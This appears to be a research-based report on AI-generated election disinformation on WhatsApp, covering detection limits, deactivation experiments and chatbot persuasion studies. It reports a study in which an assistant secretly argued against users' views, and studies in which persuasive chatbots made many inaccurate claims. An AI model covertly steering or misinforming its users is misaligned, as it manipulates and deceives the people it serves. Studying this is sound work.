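All these methods work better when people pass on the same item. The most reported falsehood in the tiplines was a video claiming that a vote would not count if the voter pressed "Confirm" too quickly. Fact-checkers received it 210 times, so they could see that it was worth their attention. If 210 people had each sent in a separately generated video making the same claim, each video might have looked like a one-off. The rumour would have been just as widespread, but far harder to notice among thousands of single items. Such items already made up 78% of the groups in the tipline data.

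This affects images and videos most. Two pictures that AI generates from the same prompt can show the same scene from different angles, and PDQ will not match them. Reworded texts are easier to connect. A search for identical texts will miss them, but matching by meaning tolerates different wording.

AI can also help researchers. A language model can extract the claim from a message or video transcript, so that software can count claims instead of files. Cardenuto and colleagues used a Brazilian model, Sabiá-3, for the simpler task of identifying posts about vaccines. On 600 posts labelled by experts, it scored 90% on a measure that combines missed posts and false alarms. But it gave no answer for about 1.4 million of the four million posts, sometimes because they had only a few words. Short messages are also common in chats, and their meaning often depends on the surrounding conversation.

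### Signs that AI made something

Once a researcher has the file, three kinds of evidence can help establish its origin: traces in the content, a watermark, and a record attached to the file.

Detection software looks for traces left by AI generators, such as unnatural textures, odd rhythms in a voice, or lips that do not quite match the sound. Developers train it to recognize them using many real and synthetic examples. It usually produces a score, and someone has to decide how high a score counts as AI. Many of the traces are in the fine detail, which WhatsApp reduces when it compresses photos and videos to save data. The file that reaches a fact-checker has often passed through TikTok, a phone's gallery and two or three chats, and each new upload can remove more detail. Compression can also leave marks that make a detector flag real media as AI. Detectors need regular retraining because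 each new generator leaves different traces.

Some AI tools, such as those using Google's SynthID, add a watermark to a picture, video or recording while making it. The watermark is a pattern too faint for people to see or hear, but the right software can detect it. Because the pattern runs through the whole picture, it can survive ordinary compression, though heavy or repeated compression weakens it. The larger problem is that only some companies add watermarks, and people can run freely downloadable models that add none. Each watermark may also need its own detection software.

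Provenance metadata is a signed record of the tool that made a file and any later edits. The main industry standard is C2PA. The record is stored alongside the picture rather than in it, so an app that makes a new compressed copy usually leaves it out. Provenance metadata is therefore least useful in WhatsApp groups, where people most need it, and works best where a picture is first published.

A valid AI watermark or metadata label is strong evidence that AI made an item. The lack of one is almost no evidence that a person made it, because neither a real photograph nor a deepfake from a tool that doesn't mark its output will show a mark after being sent through WhatsApp.

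Visible labels depend on people choosing to add them. Agência Brasil reported that in VigIA's first batch, 37 AI-made items on the official accounts of candidates and parties had no label, although Brazilian rules require one.

How well detectors work on real political content is still uncertain, but the evidence is discouraging. According to the OECD, detection tools frequently failed to identify the 40 or more viral AI items in the study by Lupa and FAAP. This doesn't give a reliable failure rate, because "frequently" is imprecise and the viral items were not a random sample. Still, many Brazilians had seen these items and researchers had identified them as AI, so the tools were failing on content that mattered. The sample could not include fakes that both the tools and the researchers missed.

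*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) is a US study of how much AI content candidates publish. It used GPT-5.4-mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model, to find AI images. The model was first tested on 340 images from an earlier study of posts on X, half of them AI-made, and agreed with the existing labels 78.3% of the time. Missed AI images made up 16.5% of the whole set and false alarms 5.2%. Since half of the images were AI-made, the model missed about a third of the AI images and wrongly flagged about a tenth of the others. Specialised detectors may do better, and images copied from WhatsApp may be harder to classify.

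AI-written text is even harder to detect in a chat. Gueorguieva and colleagues used a commercial detector, Pangram, which needs at least 70 tokens (words or pieces of words) and works best on full sentences and more than 100 words. They left out shorter texts and anything not in English. Texts sent to the Brazilian tiplines in 2022 averaged roughly 100 words, so many chain messages would be long enough for such a detector, if it worked equally well in Portuguese. An ordinary chat reply would be far too short. Detection therefore fails almost completely when AI is used to answer thousands of people individually, which is the use that the 2018 senders could least have imitated.

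Recorded speech has some of the same problems. A publication by Brazil's data protection authority gives the example of a fake WhatsApp voice message that seems to come from someone the recipient knows. Voice messages are short, compressed and often noisy. Experts and software could not settle whether the alleged vote-buying recording from Fortaleza in 2024 was real.

Laboratories can study files more closely but can handle only a few. Pesquisa FAPESP (2026) reports that Recod.ai, the laboratory at the State University of Campinas that works with VigIA, received 20 suspicious videos in 2025 through a partnership with the human rights organisation Witness, and analysed about ten more in the first months of 2026. Researchers are also trying to make the results easier to use. *Na eleição, a corrida também é para detectar o uso de IA* (Rossini, 2026) describes work on models that output an explanation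 of the signs of fabrication they find, such as a shadow that falls the wrong way. A fact-checker or judge can check that explanation themselves, which they can't do with a score of 0.8.

Platforms that can see the content can search for a known face, which is easier than deciding whether any given video is synthetic. In August 2026 the TSE and Google announced a YouTube tool that finds AI videos reproducing a candidate's likeness. *TSE e Google lançam ferramenta para mapear deepfakes de candidatos nas eleições* (Nery, 2026) reports a promised turnaround of two days. WhatsApp cannot scan private chats in this way. Even if it could, two days would be slow, since most of the images in the 2018 study of Brazilian groups had stopped appearing by then.

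### Why a flag is often wrong

When AI content is rare, most of the items that even a fairly good detector flags are not AI-made. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector catches 80% of AI items and wrongly flags 10% of the others, and a researcher runs it on 10,000 items from chats.

| AI items among the 10,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 80 | 990 | 7% |
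| 500 (5%) | 400 | 950 | 30% |
| 2,500 (25%) | 2,000 | 750 | 73% |

In general, if p is the share of items that AI made, d the share of AI items the detector catches and f the share of other items it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

The detector is equally good in all three rows, which differ only in the share of content made by AI. The 1% row is close to what the Uttar Pradesh study found among viral messages, and the 25% row matches AI's share of Lupa's fact-checks in 2025. Someone who tested the detector on a fact-checker's files would think it useful, but in ordinary chats more than nine in ten of its flags would be wrong.

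The American study shows how much detection errors can affect counts. Gueorguieva and colleagues' image model flagged 6.1% of 104,562 campaign images, but in testing it had wrongly flagged about 10% of images that were not AI. At that rate, it would have flagged about 10% of the campaign images even if none were AI. Its false alarm rate must therefore have been lower on the campaign images, but nobody knows how much lower. If it made no false alarms and still caught two thirds of AI images, the true share was about 9%. If it wrongly flagged 5% of non-AI images, the true share was under 2%. Gueorguieva and colleagues limit their claim to "detectable" AI content. Their finding that the amount rose over time is more reliable than their estimate of its level, provided that the error rates stayed similar.

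VigIA avoids most false alarms by starting from suspicious posts. If AI made 95% of its items, as its researchers concluded, 99% of the illustrative detector's flags would be correct. The main problem would be missed AI items. Of every 1,000 items, the detector would clear 235 as not AI, including 190 that AI had made. A human reviewer of such a collection therefore helps most by rechecking the items the detector has cleared.

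Using several tools, as Bezerra reports that VigIA did, can help a lot. If three detectors as good as the one in the example made mistakes independently, accepting the majority's answer would catch 90% of AI items and wrongly flag 3% of the others. In the row with 5% AI content, the share of flags that are right would rise from 30% to 63%. Combining real detectors helps less because they tend to fail on the same files, such as blurry, heavily compressed videos. Agreement between three tools is also weaker evidence if their developers trained them on similar examples.

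In many disputes, it is more useful to find out whether a story is true than whether AI was involved. A fact-checker can locate the original footage or ask the supposed speaker, and neither step depends on the quality of the file. Such checks were already much of fact-checkers' work in 2018. They don't help to count AI content, or to settle cases where a private recording has no original to compare it with and the speaker has an obvious reason to deny it.

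### What WhatsApp can see without reading messages

WhatsApp has evidence about accounts that researchers lack. Despite encryption, it can observe how fast an account sends messages, how many people it contacts for the first time, and how often recipients block or report it. The bulk-messaging business that advertised up to 75,000 messages a day in 2018 would have had to send almost one a second around the clock to reach that volume. Even spread over many accounts, that rate is hard to mistake for ordinary personal use.

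Behaviour is much less useful for telling whether AI wrote a message, because software can send the same human-written text to thousands of people and a volunteer can paste an AI-written paragraph into a family group. An AI system that answers people one at a time is harder to classify, because its messaging pattern may look like that of a busy shop replying to customers.

User reports fill part of this gap. WhatsApp could run a detector on the messages it receives with each report. AI content is probably more common among reported messages than in chats as a whole, so a larger share of the detector's flags would be correct. However, reports have the same blind spot as tiplines, because people are much more likely to report a stranger who annoys them than a cousin who has forwarded a convincing video.

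## What exposure does to voters

A false message that reaches a voter's phone may have no effect, because the voter may not open it, may not believe it, or may already hold the opinion it supports. Most research on groups and tiplines counts messages, so it cannot show whether they change beliefs or votes.

Comparing people who see a lot of false content with people who see little doesn't show what exposure does either. UC San Diego's *Spanish-Language Social Media Increases Latinos’ Vulnerability to Misinformation* reports that US Latinos who relied on Spanish-language social media for news were 11 to 20 percentage points more likely to believe false political narratives than those who used English-language content. Social media may have caused some of that gap, but the two groups probably also differ in age, schooling and how long they have lived in the country. To isolate the effect of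 exposure, researchers have to randomly vary what people see. A deactivation experiment does this by paying randomly chosen people to stop or limit their use of an app and comparing them with a control group.

### Three weeks without pictures, video or audio

*Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds* (Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) reports a WhatsApp experiment run during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Earlier studies had paid people in the United States and in Bosnia and Herzegovina to leave Facebook altogether. Few Brazilians could give up WhatsApp for weeks, so the researchers asked participants to avoid images, video and audio, the formats in which most viral rumours spread, but not text messages.

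*The effects of WhatsApp on exposure to misinformation and political attitudes* (Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues, 2023), an earlier presentation of the work, describes the recruitment. Starting on 8 September, Facebook advertisements drew 1,947 people. The researchers invited 1,135 of them, and 773 enrolled. From 15 September, the treatment group turned off WhatsApp's automatic media downloads and agreed not to tap on any media for three weeks, until three days after the first round. The control group did the same for only three days. Both groups were therefore willing to do the task for money and differed only in how long they did it. Participants sent weekly screenshots of WhatsApp's storage figures to show that they had complied. In total, 732 people completed the study.

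In the final survey described in *Deactivation Experiments* (Ventura and Tucker, 2025), participants saw eight headlines, four true and four false, and said whether they had seen each story before and whether they thought it was true. The false stories came from fact-checkers' websites. One claimed that the electoral court would annul the vote of anyone who chose a president but left the other races blank.

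People who had avoided media recalled fewer of the false rumours, by 0.38 standard deviations. That is roughly 0.4 fewer of the four false stories, if people typically differed from the average by about one story. Recall of true headlines also fell, but much less, which suggests that WhatsApp media bring voters a larger share of the false stories in circulation than of the true ones. Recall is an imperfect measure, because someone paid to avoid media may be readier to say they hadn't seen a story. But that should affect true and false headlines about equally, so it doesn't easily explain the gap.

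The treatment group was no better at judging which headlines were true. It also resembled the control group in well-being and in how people felt about the campaign's issues and voters on the other side. One possible reason accuracy didn't improve is that the treatment group missed real news along with the rumours. UC Davis' *Does Following News on Social Media Help People Tell Fact from Fiction?* describes a study that added mainstream news to people's social media, including WhatsApp, without removing anything, and found that they got better at telling true stories from false ones.

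The average also combined two opposite changes: participants who had received political content on WhatsApp several times a day became better at identifying false rumours when they avoided media, while those who had rarely received any became worse. The media may have been mostly misleading for heavy users but somewhat informative for light users. The researchers did not commit to this comparison in advance, and dividing a small sample into groups makes chance patterns more likely, so the result is a reason to study heavy users separately but not yet a firm finding.

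### A longer test in three countries

Majumdar, Ventura and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2024, before Brazil's municipal elections and the national elections in India and South Africa (*Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections*, 2025). They enrolled 2,426 people, and the final sample included 2,220: 825 in Brazil, 653 in India and 742 in South Africa. For four weeks, some participants avoided media, as in 2022, and others limited their total time on WhatsApp. Each treatment had its own control group, which followed the same rule for three days.

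The abstract of *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* lists a daily limit of ten minutes, although several of the researchers' conference presentations list five. Either limit is severe for someone who uses the app for work and family, so the payments were generous. Ventura (2024), in *Misinformation Exposure Beyond Traditional Feeds*, reports that everyone could earn $15 for completing surveys and sending screenshots, and that those who kept to a four-week restriction earned another $45.

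The restrictions reduced exposure to misinformation and uncivil political discussion, but participants also kept up less with political news. Their political attitudes did not shift. Participants reported how they felt about the main parties, ethnic or religious groups, and the candidates, and the question about candidates comes closest to measuring persuasion. An early analysis of India and South Africa found an effect on identity-based prejudice in India, but that exception does not appear in the abstract for all three countries. Unlike in 2022, people felt better after the restriction, especially if they spent the time on offline activities.

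### How large an effect the experiments could have missed

When researchers find no significant effect, their estimate is too close to zero for them to distinguish it from chance. The true effect may still be above or below zero, and a 95% confidence interval shows the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. Its width depends mainly on the number of participants. With N people divided equally between treatment and control, the interval extends either side of the estimate by about

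1.96 × 2 / √N standard deviations

The table applies this formula to the two experiments. The last column shows the share of an evenly divided electorate that would switch from one candidate to the other if everyone's preference moved by the resulting amount.

| Comparison | Participants | Margin either side (standard deviations) | Share of voters who would switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, 2022 | 732 | 0.14 | 5.8% |
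| Brazil, 2024, both treatments | 825 | 0.14 | 5.4% |
| Three countries, one treatment (half the sample) | 1,110 | 0.12 | 4.7% |
| Three countries, both treatments | 2,220 | 0.08 | 3.3% |

These intervals are approximations from the sample sizes, not the researchers' own. Adjusting for participants' answers before the experiment can narrow them, by about 30% if those answers explain half of the variation between people. The same approximation gives an interval of about 0.24 to 0.52 for the 0.38 fall in recall of false rumours, so chance is unlikely to explain the fall.

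The attitude results are less conclusive. Lula won in 2026 by 3.58 percentage points, so 1.8% of voters switching would have reversed the result. That is a shift of about 0.045 standard deviations, which is smaller than the margin in every row of the table. An experiment would need around 15,500 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Ventura and colleagues described the 2022 study as "unable to detect small to moderate effects" on attitudes, and Ventura later called it low-powered. The two experiments make it unlikely that a few weeks of WhatsApp media transform the average user's opinions, but they cannot rule out an effect large enough to decide a close election.

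The 2022 experiment limits the possible effect of taking a break from WhatsApp media more tightly than the effect of the rumours themselves, because the treatment removed only some of the false content people saw. It lowered their recall of rumours by 0.38 standard deviations. Suppose their accuracy changed by 0.14, the most that an interval centred on zero would allow. If rumours were the only cause and the effect was proportional, one full standard deviation of exposure would change accuracy by 0.14 / 0.38, or almost 0.4, which would be a substantial effect.

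Avoiding all media also removes propaganda from both sides. A Bolsonaro supporter in the treatment group missed false videos about both Lula and Bolsonaro. If each kind had a small effect, the effects would partly cancel out. A campaign that used AI to flood chats with material for only one candidate could have an effect that this design would not detect.

Results from other platforms make a large average effect less likely. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* reports an experiment during that year's US election that cut what participants saw from untrustworthy sources by about 70% over several months. The reduction had no measurable effect on attitudes, even among people who had previously seen a lot of such content. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) reviewed the behavioural research in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* and concluded that public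 debate often overstates how much problematic content the average person sees. If a few people see most of it, the average effect can be tiny while the effect on those few is larger.

The American result has a weakness that also matters in Brazil. *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a critique published by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), points out that the study counted a source as untrustworthy only if fact-checkers had repeatedly flagged it. Fact-checkers working with Meta published only about 300 American fact-checks in January 2020, though software then applied their verdicts to many more posts. For COVID vaccines, UTS cites an estimate that unflagged misleading content had 46 times the total impact of the content fact-checkers flagged. Much of Brazil's misleading political content is also of this kind, such as an exaggerated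 statistic or a real photograph with a slanted caption. The WhatsApp experiments partly avoid the problem because participants gave up all media, not just listed items, but the researchers still tested accuracy with rumours that fact-checkers had already found.

### What a few weeks' absence leaves out

By September 2022, Brazilians had been hearing for four years that their voting machines were rigged. Someone who already believed this would not forget it after three weeks without videos. Of the messages about electoral fraud that Regattieri and Salles collected, 84% dated from before the official campaign began in mid-August 2022. The daily average rose from about 380 to about 630 between then and the first round, and fell back to about 390 before the runoff. The experiment measured the effect of going without videos near the end of a long campaign. Estimating the whole campaign's effect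 would require comparing people who had experienced it with similar people who had not, and Brazilians who had not would have been hard to find by 2022.

The participants also stayed in contact with people who were still watching the videos, so a woman who avoided media for three weeks could still hear about a false video from her brother at lunch. If a rumour changes what a whole church or neighbourhood assumes, it affects the treatment and control groups there equally, and comparing them will show no difference. To measure such an effect, researchers would have to reduce exposure across some entire communities and leave others alone. The comparison also misses effects that reach voters through politicians, because when a WhatsApp rumour leads a candidate to repeat it on television, both groups see the broadcast.

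An experiment in India added political content instead of removing it. Carney (2023), in *The Effect of Social Media on Voters*, randomly invited people in Tamil Nadu to join WhatsApp groups run by political parties. Joining increased their political knowledge, made them better at distinguishing true news from false, and moved their preferences towards the party that ran the group. These findings are consistent with the Brazilian null results, because Carney's participants received new material from one side and met other members, while the Brazilians temporarily lost some of what they already received from all sides.

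Discussion among members seems to have made party groups in Tamil Nadu more influential. VoxDev's *How does social media influence democracy?* reports that effects were smaller and less statistically certain in groups that carried only the party's own messages than in groups where members could also talk to one another. Generative AI makes party broadcasts cheaper, but broadcasts alone were the weaker form of influence in this experiment. An AI system that takes part in the discussion would be closer to the stronger form, but the experiment tested conversation between people, and the evidence on AI dialogue comes from different studies.

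In a study of scientific news in Argentina, participants were more distrustful of stories they believed a personal contact had sent than of stories with no information about the sender, according to First Draft's *When it comes to scientific information, WhatsApp users in Argentina*. They were also more distrustful of false stories about vaccines and climate change than of true ones. A personal connection may do more to get a message opened than to get it believed, although people may have stronger reasons to believe a convenient story about electoral politics than one about science.

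In Chile, Scherman and colleagues (2022) found that using WhatsApp made people think politics was more polarised but did not make them dislike the other side more, according to a summary by the political scientist Martín Merchán. If that is right, the app can change how people see their fellow citizens without changing how they feel about the parties. This could matter for fraud claims, because a voter who sees only angry supporters of one candidate may conclude that the other could not have won honestly.

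### Belief in fraud and the attack of 8 January 2023

A campaign can bring a crowd to the capital without persuading the average voter. On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, supporters of Jair Bolsonaro broke into Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. Bolsonaro had received about 58 million votes in the runoff. If 4,000 people took part in the attack, they were about one in 14,500 of his voters. A random sample of 732 Brazilians would almost certainly have included none of them, so the 2022 experiment could not have detected a change in people's willingness to join.

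The long campaign of fraud claims before the attack is well documented. Besides alleging fraud, Bolsonaro and his allies proposed that the voting machines print a paper record of each vote. Congress rejected the proposal in August 2021. Regattieri and Salles describe how supporters spread the false claim that the machines were rigged together with the supposed solution. After the runoff, Bolsonaro's supporters camped outside army barracks and called for the military to intervene. In the days before the attack, invitations to travel to Brasília circulated on messaging apps and open platforms, some under the code name "Festa da Selma" (Selma's party). In October 2023 a congressional inquiry accused Bolsonaro of engineering a coup attempt, and in September 2025 the Supreme Court convicted him of plotting one.

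The role of WhatsApp and Telegram in moving people from belief to action is less certain. Regattieri and Salles found that WhatsApp messages about fraud became more frequent around rallies for the printed ballot, and suggest that supporters used the groups to mobilise, share logistical information and recruit. This is a reasonable inference, but people also talk more about a rally because it is in the news. Their data ends on 30 October 2022, ten weeks before the attack. Other studies followed public groups through January 2023, but none connects a particular message to a particular person who went to Brasília.

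The supporters also had other ways to organise. Thousands met face to face in the camps every day for two months, and someone had to pay for buses. The apps made it easier to tell people in distant towns when and where to go, which probably helped the crowd gather quickly. It is much harder to say whether the attack would have happened without the apps. In a 2023 presentation, *WhatsApp increases users’ exposure to false rumors but has limited effects*, Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues warned against concluding from their null results that the app plays no role in politics. They did not rule out its use by malicious actors to mobilise and organise people, and thought the effects might be larger in groups that are hard for researchers to reach.

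The aftermath of the 2026 runoff suggests that much depends on political leaders. Capoccia reports that fraud claims spread as far as Italian social media. But Flávio Bolsonaro's own party accepted the defeat, and he soon dropped his demand for annulment. Supporters had received no such signal in late 2022, when Jair Bolsonaro never plainly conceded and his party asked the electoral court to throw out votes from older machines. The two years also differed in other ways. By 2026, the courts had sentenced many participants in the attack to long prison terms, which gave others a strong reason not to repeat it.

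AI would have changed little about the material used to mobilise people in 2023. An invitation needs a date, a place and perhaps a phone number for the bus, and a volunteer can write one in a minute. An AI system could help a small team of organisers do more, such as answer hundreds of questions about transport or find group members who sound ready to act. They would still need people who believed the election had been stolen and were prepared to travel.

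Harassment also does harm without changing anyone's vote. A fake sexual image, like those reported in Brazil's 2024 municipal elections, can humiliate a candidate even when every viewer knows it is false, and fear of another one may lead her to stay off social media or not stand again. A survey of voters would not measure this harm, because it falls on the candidate. AI is likely to affect harassment more than persuasion, since one person can now make a convincing image of any candidate from a few ordinary photographs, which in 2018 took some skill with image-editing software.

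### When a politician calls a real recording fake

Convincing fakes also let a politician caught on a real recording claim that AI made it, a benefit that researchers call the liar's dividend. Such denials are hard to disprove. In Fortaleza, the candidate André Fernandes called the vote-buying recording an imitation of his voice, and neither experts nor software could determine whether it was. That uncertainty protected him if the recording was real, but left him under suspicion if it was fake.

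A case from Tamil Nadu had a clearer outcome. In 2023 the state's finance minister, Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, said that leaked recordings in which he appeared to accuse members of his own party of corruption were AI-generated. The news site Rest of World asked specialists to examine two of the recordings. The specialists were unsure about the first, which was noisy, but agreed that the second was authentic. They needed a fairly clean file to reach that conclusion, and files from WhatsApp often have worse sound quality.

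When AI makes recordings easy to fake, even a genuine recording becomes weaker evidence. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 50% chance that a mayor buys votes, and then hears a recording of him arranging it. If such a recording is 20 times as likely to exist when he is guilty as when he is innocent, the voter should now be 20 / (20 + 1), or about 95%, sure of his guilt. If fakes are so easy to make that the recording is only three times as likely to exist when he is guilty, the voter should be 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%, sure.

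*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) supports part of this argument with experiments on more than 15,000 adults in the United States. Politicians who dismissed a true scandal as misinformation gained more support than those who did not respond, but mainly when participants had read about the scandal rather than seen it on video. The data were collected before realistic AI video was widely available, so video evidence may be less effective against false denials today. Brazilian voters hear many political claims as WhatsApp audio, which the experiments did not test and which is easier to fake than video.

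General warnings about AI may therefore also do harm. A voter who learns to doubt every recording is less likely to be fooled by a deepfake, but also less likely to believe a real recording. This can happen even when few fakes are circulating, if enough people believe that any recording could be fake. By 2026 Brazilians had plenty of reasons to believe that, including the deepfakes of journalists in their feeds and the news coverage of those deepfakes.

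### What more one-way AI content would do

The deactivation experiments help predict what would happen if AI greatly increased the number of false images, videos and recordings in people's chats. Removing most WhatsApp media for several weeks had no measurable effect on average political attitudes. Adding a similar amount would probably have even less effect per item, because people have limited time for it and many of the new items would repeat claims they already knew. Over one campaign, the average voter's attitudes would probably shift by well under 0.1 standard deviations, and perhaps by close to zero if both camps used AI about equally.

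This prediction is weakest for content that tells voters something new at the last moment. For example, the fake video of Macri withdrawing his party's candidate in Buenos Aires could have changed supporters' votes without changing any of their opinions. No deactivation experiment has tested the effect of a single message like this. A one-sided campaign in a very close race is another exception, since even a shift of 0.045 standard deviations would have reversed the Brazilian result in 2026.

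The experiments are much less reassuring about mobilisation and trust. An organiser who can reach the few thousand people most convinced of fraud does not need to persuade the average voter, and a corrupt politician benefits whenever AI leads voters to stop believing real evidence. Measuring these effects would require following committed activists and whole communities for several years, but the existing experiments followed scattered volunteers for three or four weeks.

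## Persuasion by AI chatbots and whether it transfers to messaging apps

Unlike a forwarded video, which presents the same argument to everyone, a chatbot can respond to a voter's objections. It can ask why the voter distrusts a candidate, concede a point and try a better argument for as long as the voter keeps writing. Past election disinformation on messaging apps in Latin America offers no precedent for this, so the best evidence comes from experiments in which people discuss politics with a chatbot and then report their opinions.

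### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, covering 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular position. The researchers then compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

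Some participants instead read a 200-word message written by an AI model. A message by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved it by 2.9 points more than the message did. With the larger GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.6 points more. Conversations were therefore about one and a half times as persuasive as messages. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

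The researchers then looked for what made some chatbots more persuasive than others:

| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| A model trained with ten times as much computing power | 1.6 |
| A newer GPT-4o of similar size, which OpenAI had trained differently in the final stages | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open-source models) | 2.3 |
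| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Information about the person in the conversation | 0.4 |

Personal data added little to the chatbots' persuasiveness, although fears about political AI often centre on messages tailored to each voter. A campaign without a database of voters' opinions would therefore lose only a small part of the effect. The technique is also available outside large companies. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small, freely available Llama model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by using a second model to select its replies. Someone who runs a small model privately also leaves no record with OpenAI, whereas the company could read the Russian operators' reports.

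The most persuasive chatbots made the most factual claims per conversation, but their claims were less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, of which 78% were accurate. A typical participant therefore received at least nine inaccurate claims in the first case and about two in the second.

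The falsehoods do not seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of asking a model for as many facts as possible. An honest campaign that told its chatbot to "use evidence" could therefore spread a lot of misinformation without meaning to. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive conditions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they had disagreed at the start. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

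### Conversations about candidates

A preference for a presidential candidate may be harder to change than an opinion on policy, which is often loosely held. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could change candidate preferences during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Each participant had a short conversation with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates.

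In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters about ten points. All of these effects were larger than researchers usually find for video advertisements, and roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later, according to a summary on Fabio Giglietto's website.

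The American figures are probably the better guide to a Brazilian presidential runoff. Brazilians have had opinions about Lula for decades, as Americans had about Trump, so a chatbot can tell them little new. Voters are easier to persuade in a first round like Peru's in 2026, with more than thirty candidates, because many know almost nothing about most of them.

In all three countries, the models that argued for candidates on the right made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had told them to be truthful. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, in a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), attribute this to imbalances in what the models "know".

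Chatbots seem to be at least as persuasive as skilled people in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared the two directly and found the AI more persuasive. For a campaign that can afford only a few good canvassers, this comparison matters more than any comparison with advertisements.

### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

In all of these studies, the researchers made sure that the conversation took place. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) left that to chance. They built a general assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the eight-week experiment. During the experiment, some participants had an assistant with secret instructions to argue against their view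 of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could raise the subject only when a conversation gave it a natural opening. The others had an ordinary assistant, and some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

The secret campaign moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the policy had been on a ballot, the secret campaign would have changed about 1% of votes and the open conversation 21%.

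In most conversations, the assistant had no chance to persuade anyone, because it raised basic income in only 3.4% of them. After five weeks, only a third of the treated participants had come across the subject, although the researchers had chosen it because it fits easily into talk about jobs and money. They then added an economic news story and suggested topics to the home page to create more openings, but 40% of the treated participants still never saw the policy mentioned.

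The rarity of persuasive conversations explains only part of the weak result. The secret instructions raised the share of people who had at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives about 0.07 standard deviations for those people, which is still a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose habits gave the assistant more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but did not change their minds any more. The assistant's remarks were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named the policy, against 212 in the open chat.

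Participants with the secretly persuasive assistant were slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. A company trying to steer its users would have to make its assistant argue more forcefully to have much effect, and would then risk driving them away.

The 95% confidence interval runs from zero to 0.069 standard deviations, which includes 0.045, the shift that would have reversed Brazil's 2026 runoff. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects in a prominent election than on basic income, a subject few Americans have thought about much. Their study makes a large hidden effect unlikely, but it does not rule out an AI company changing the result of a very close race.

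### What separates the experiments from a campaign

A voter can ignore a political message from an unknown number, whereas survey participants have set aside time and expect payment. Readers of the 200-word AI messages moved six or seven points, yet going without most WhatsApp media for weeks had no measurable effect on Brazilians' political attitudes. Even allowing for the limits of the WhatsApp experiments, this contrast suggests that survey experiments exaggerate the effect of one-way messages in a real campaign. The tenfold gap that Velez and colleagues found suggests that they also exaggerate the effect of conversation.

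Participants also usually know that they are talking to an AI that will try to persuade them, as Nature Asia notes about the study by Lin and colleagues. A dishonest campaign could present its chatbot as a neighbour or a party volunteer. People might then be less guarded, or they might trust it less than they would a seemingly neutral machine. Velez and colleagues cite a study in which chatbots weakened belief in conspiracy theories even when participants thought they were talking to a human, so it appears that a chatbot can persuade people who don't know it is an AI.

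These experiments did not include anyone arguing for the other side. In a real election, after talking with one party's chatbot, a voter may meet a cousin who supports the other party, watch the evening news or talk with a rival chatbot. The effects of two equally persuasive chatbots with equal access to voters might cancel out. A party with more money or fewer scruples would still gain an advantage if its opponents did not use chatbots.

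Changing someone's stated opinion also may not change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both and found sizeable effects on political behaviour. This partly answers the objection, but influencing a secret ballot cast weeks later is harder than prompting an action during or just after a conversation.

The three main studies took place in Britain, the United States, Canada and Poland, and none used a messaging app. People on WhatsApp often write a few words at a time or send voice messages while doing something else. A chatbot that persuades by supplying 20 facts in nine minutes would have to adapt to these habits, and might become much less persuasive.

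### How many votes a chatbot could win

Let N be the number of people a campaign contacts, t the share who hold a real conversation, and s the share of those who switch to the campaign's candidate. The number of voters who switch is then

N × t × s

Suppose a campaign contacts 1,000,000 people, 2% of them hold a conversation, and 3% of those switch their vote. The campaign wins 1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.03 = 600 votes. If 20% hold a conversation, it wins 6,000. The table shows how many votes it wins as both rates vary. The figures are illustrative.

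| Share who hold a conversation | 1 in 100 switch | 3 in 100 switch | 10 in 100 switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| 2% | 200 | 600 | 2,000 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 6,000 | 20,000 |

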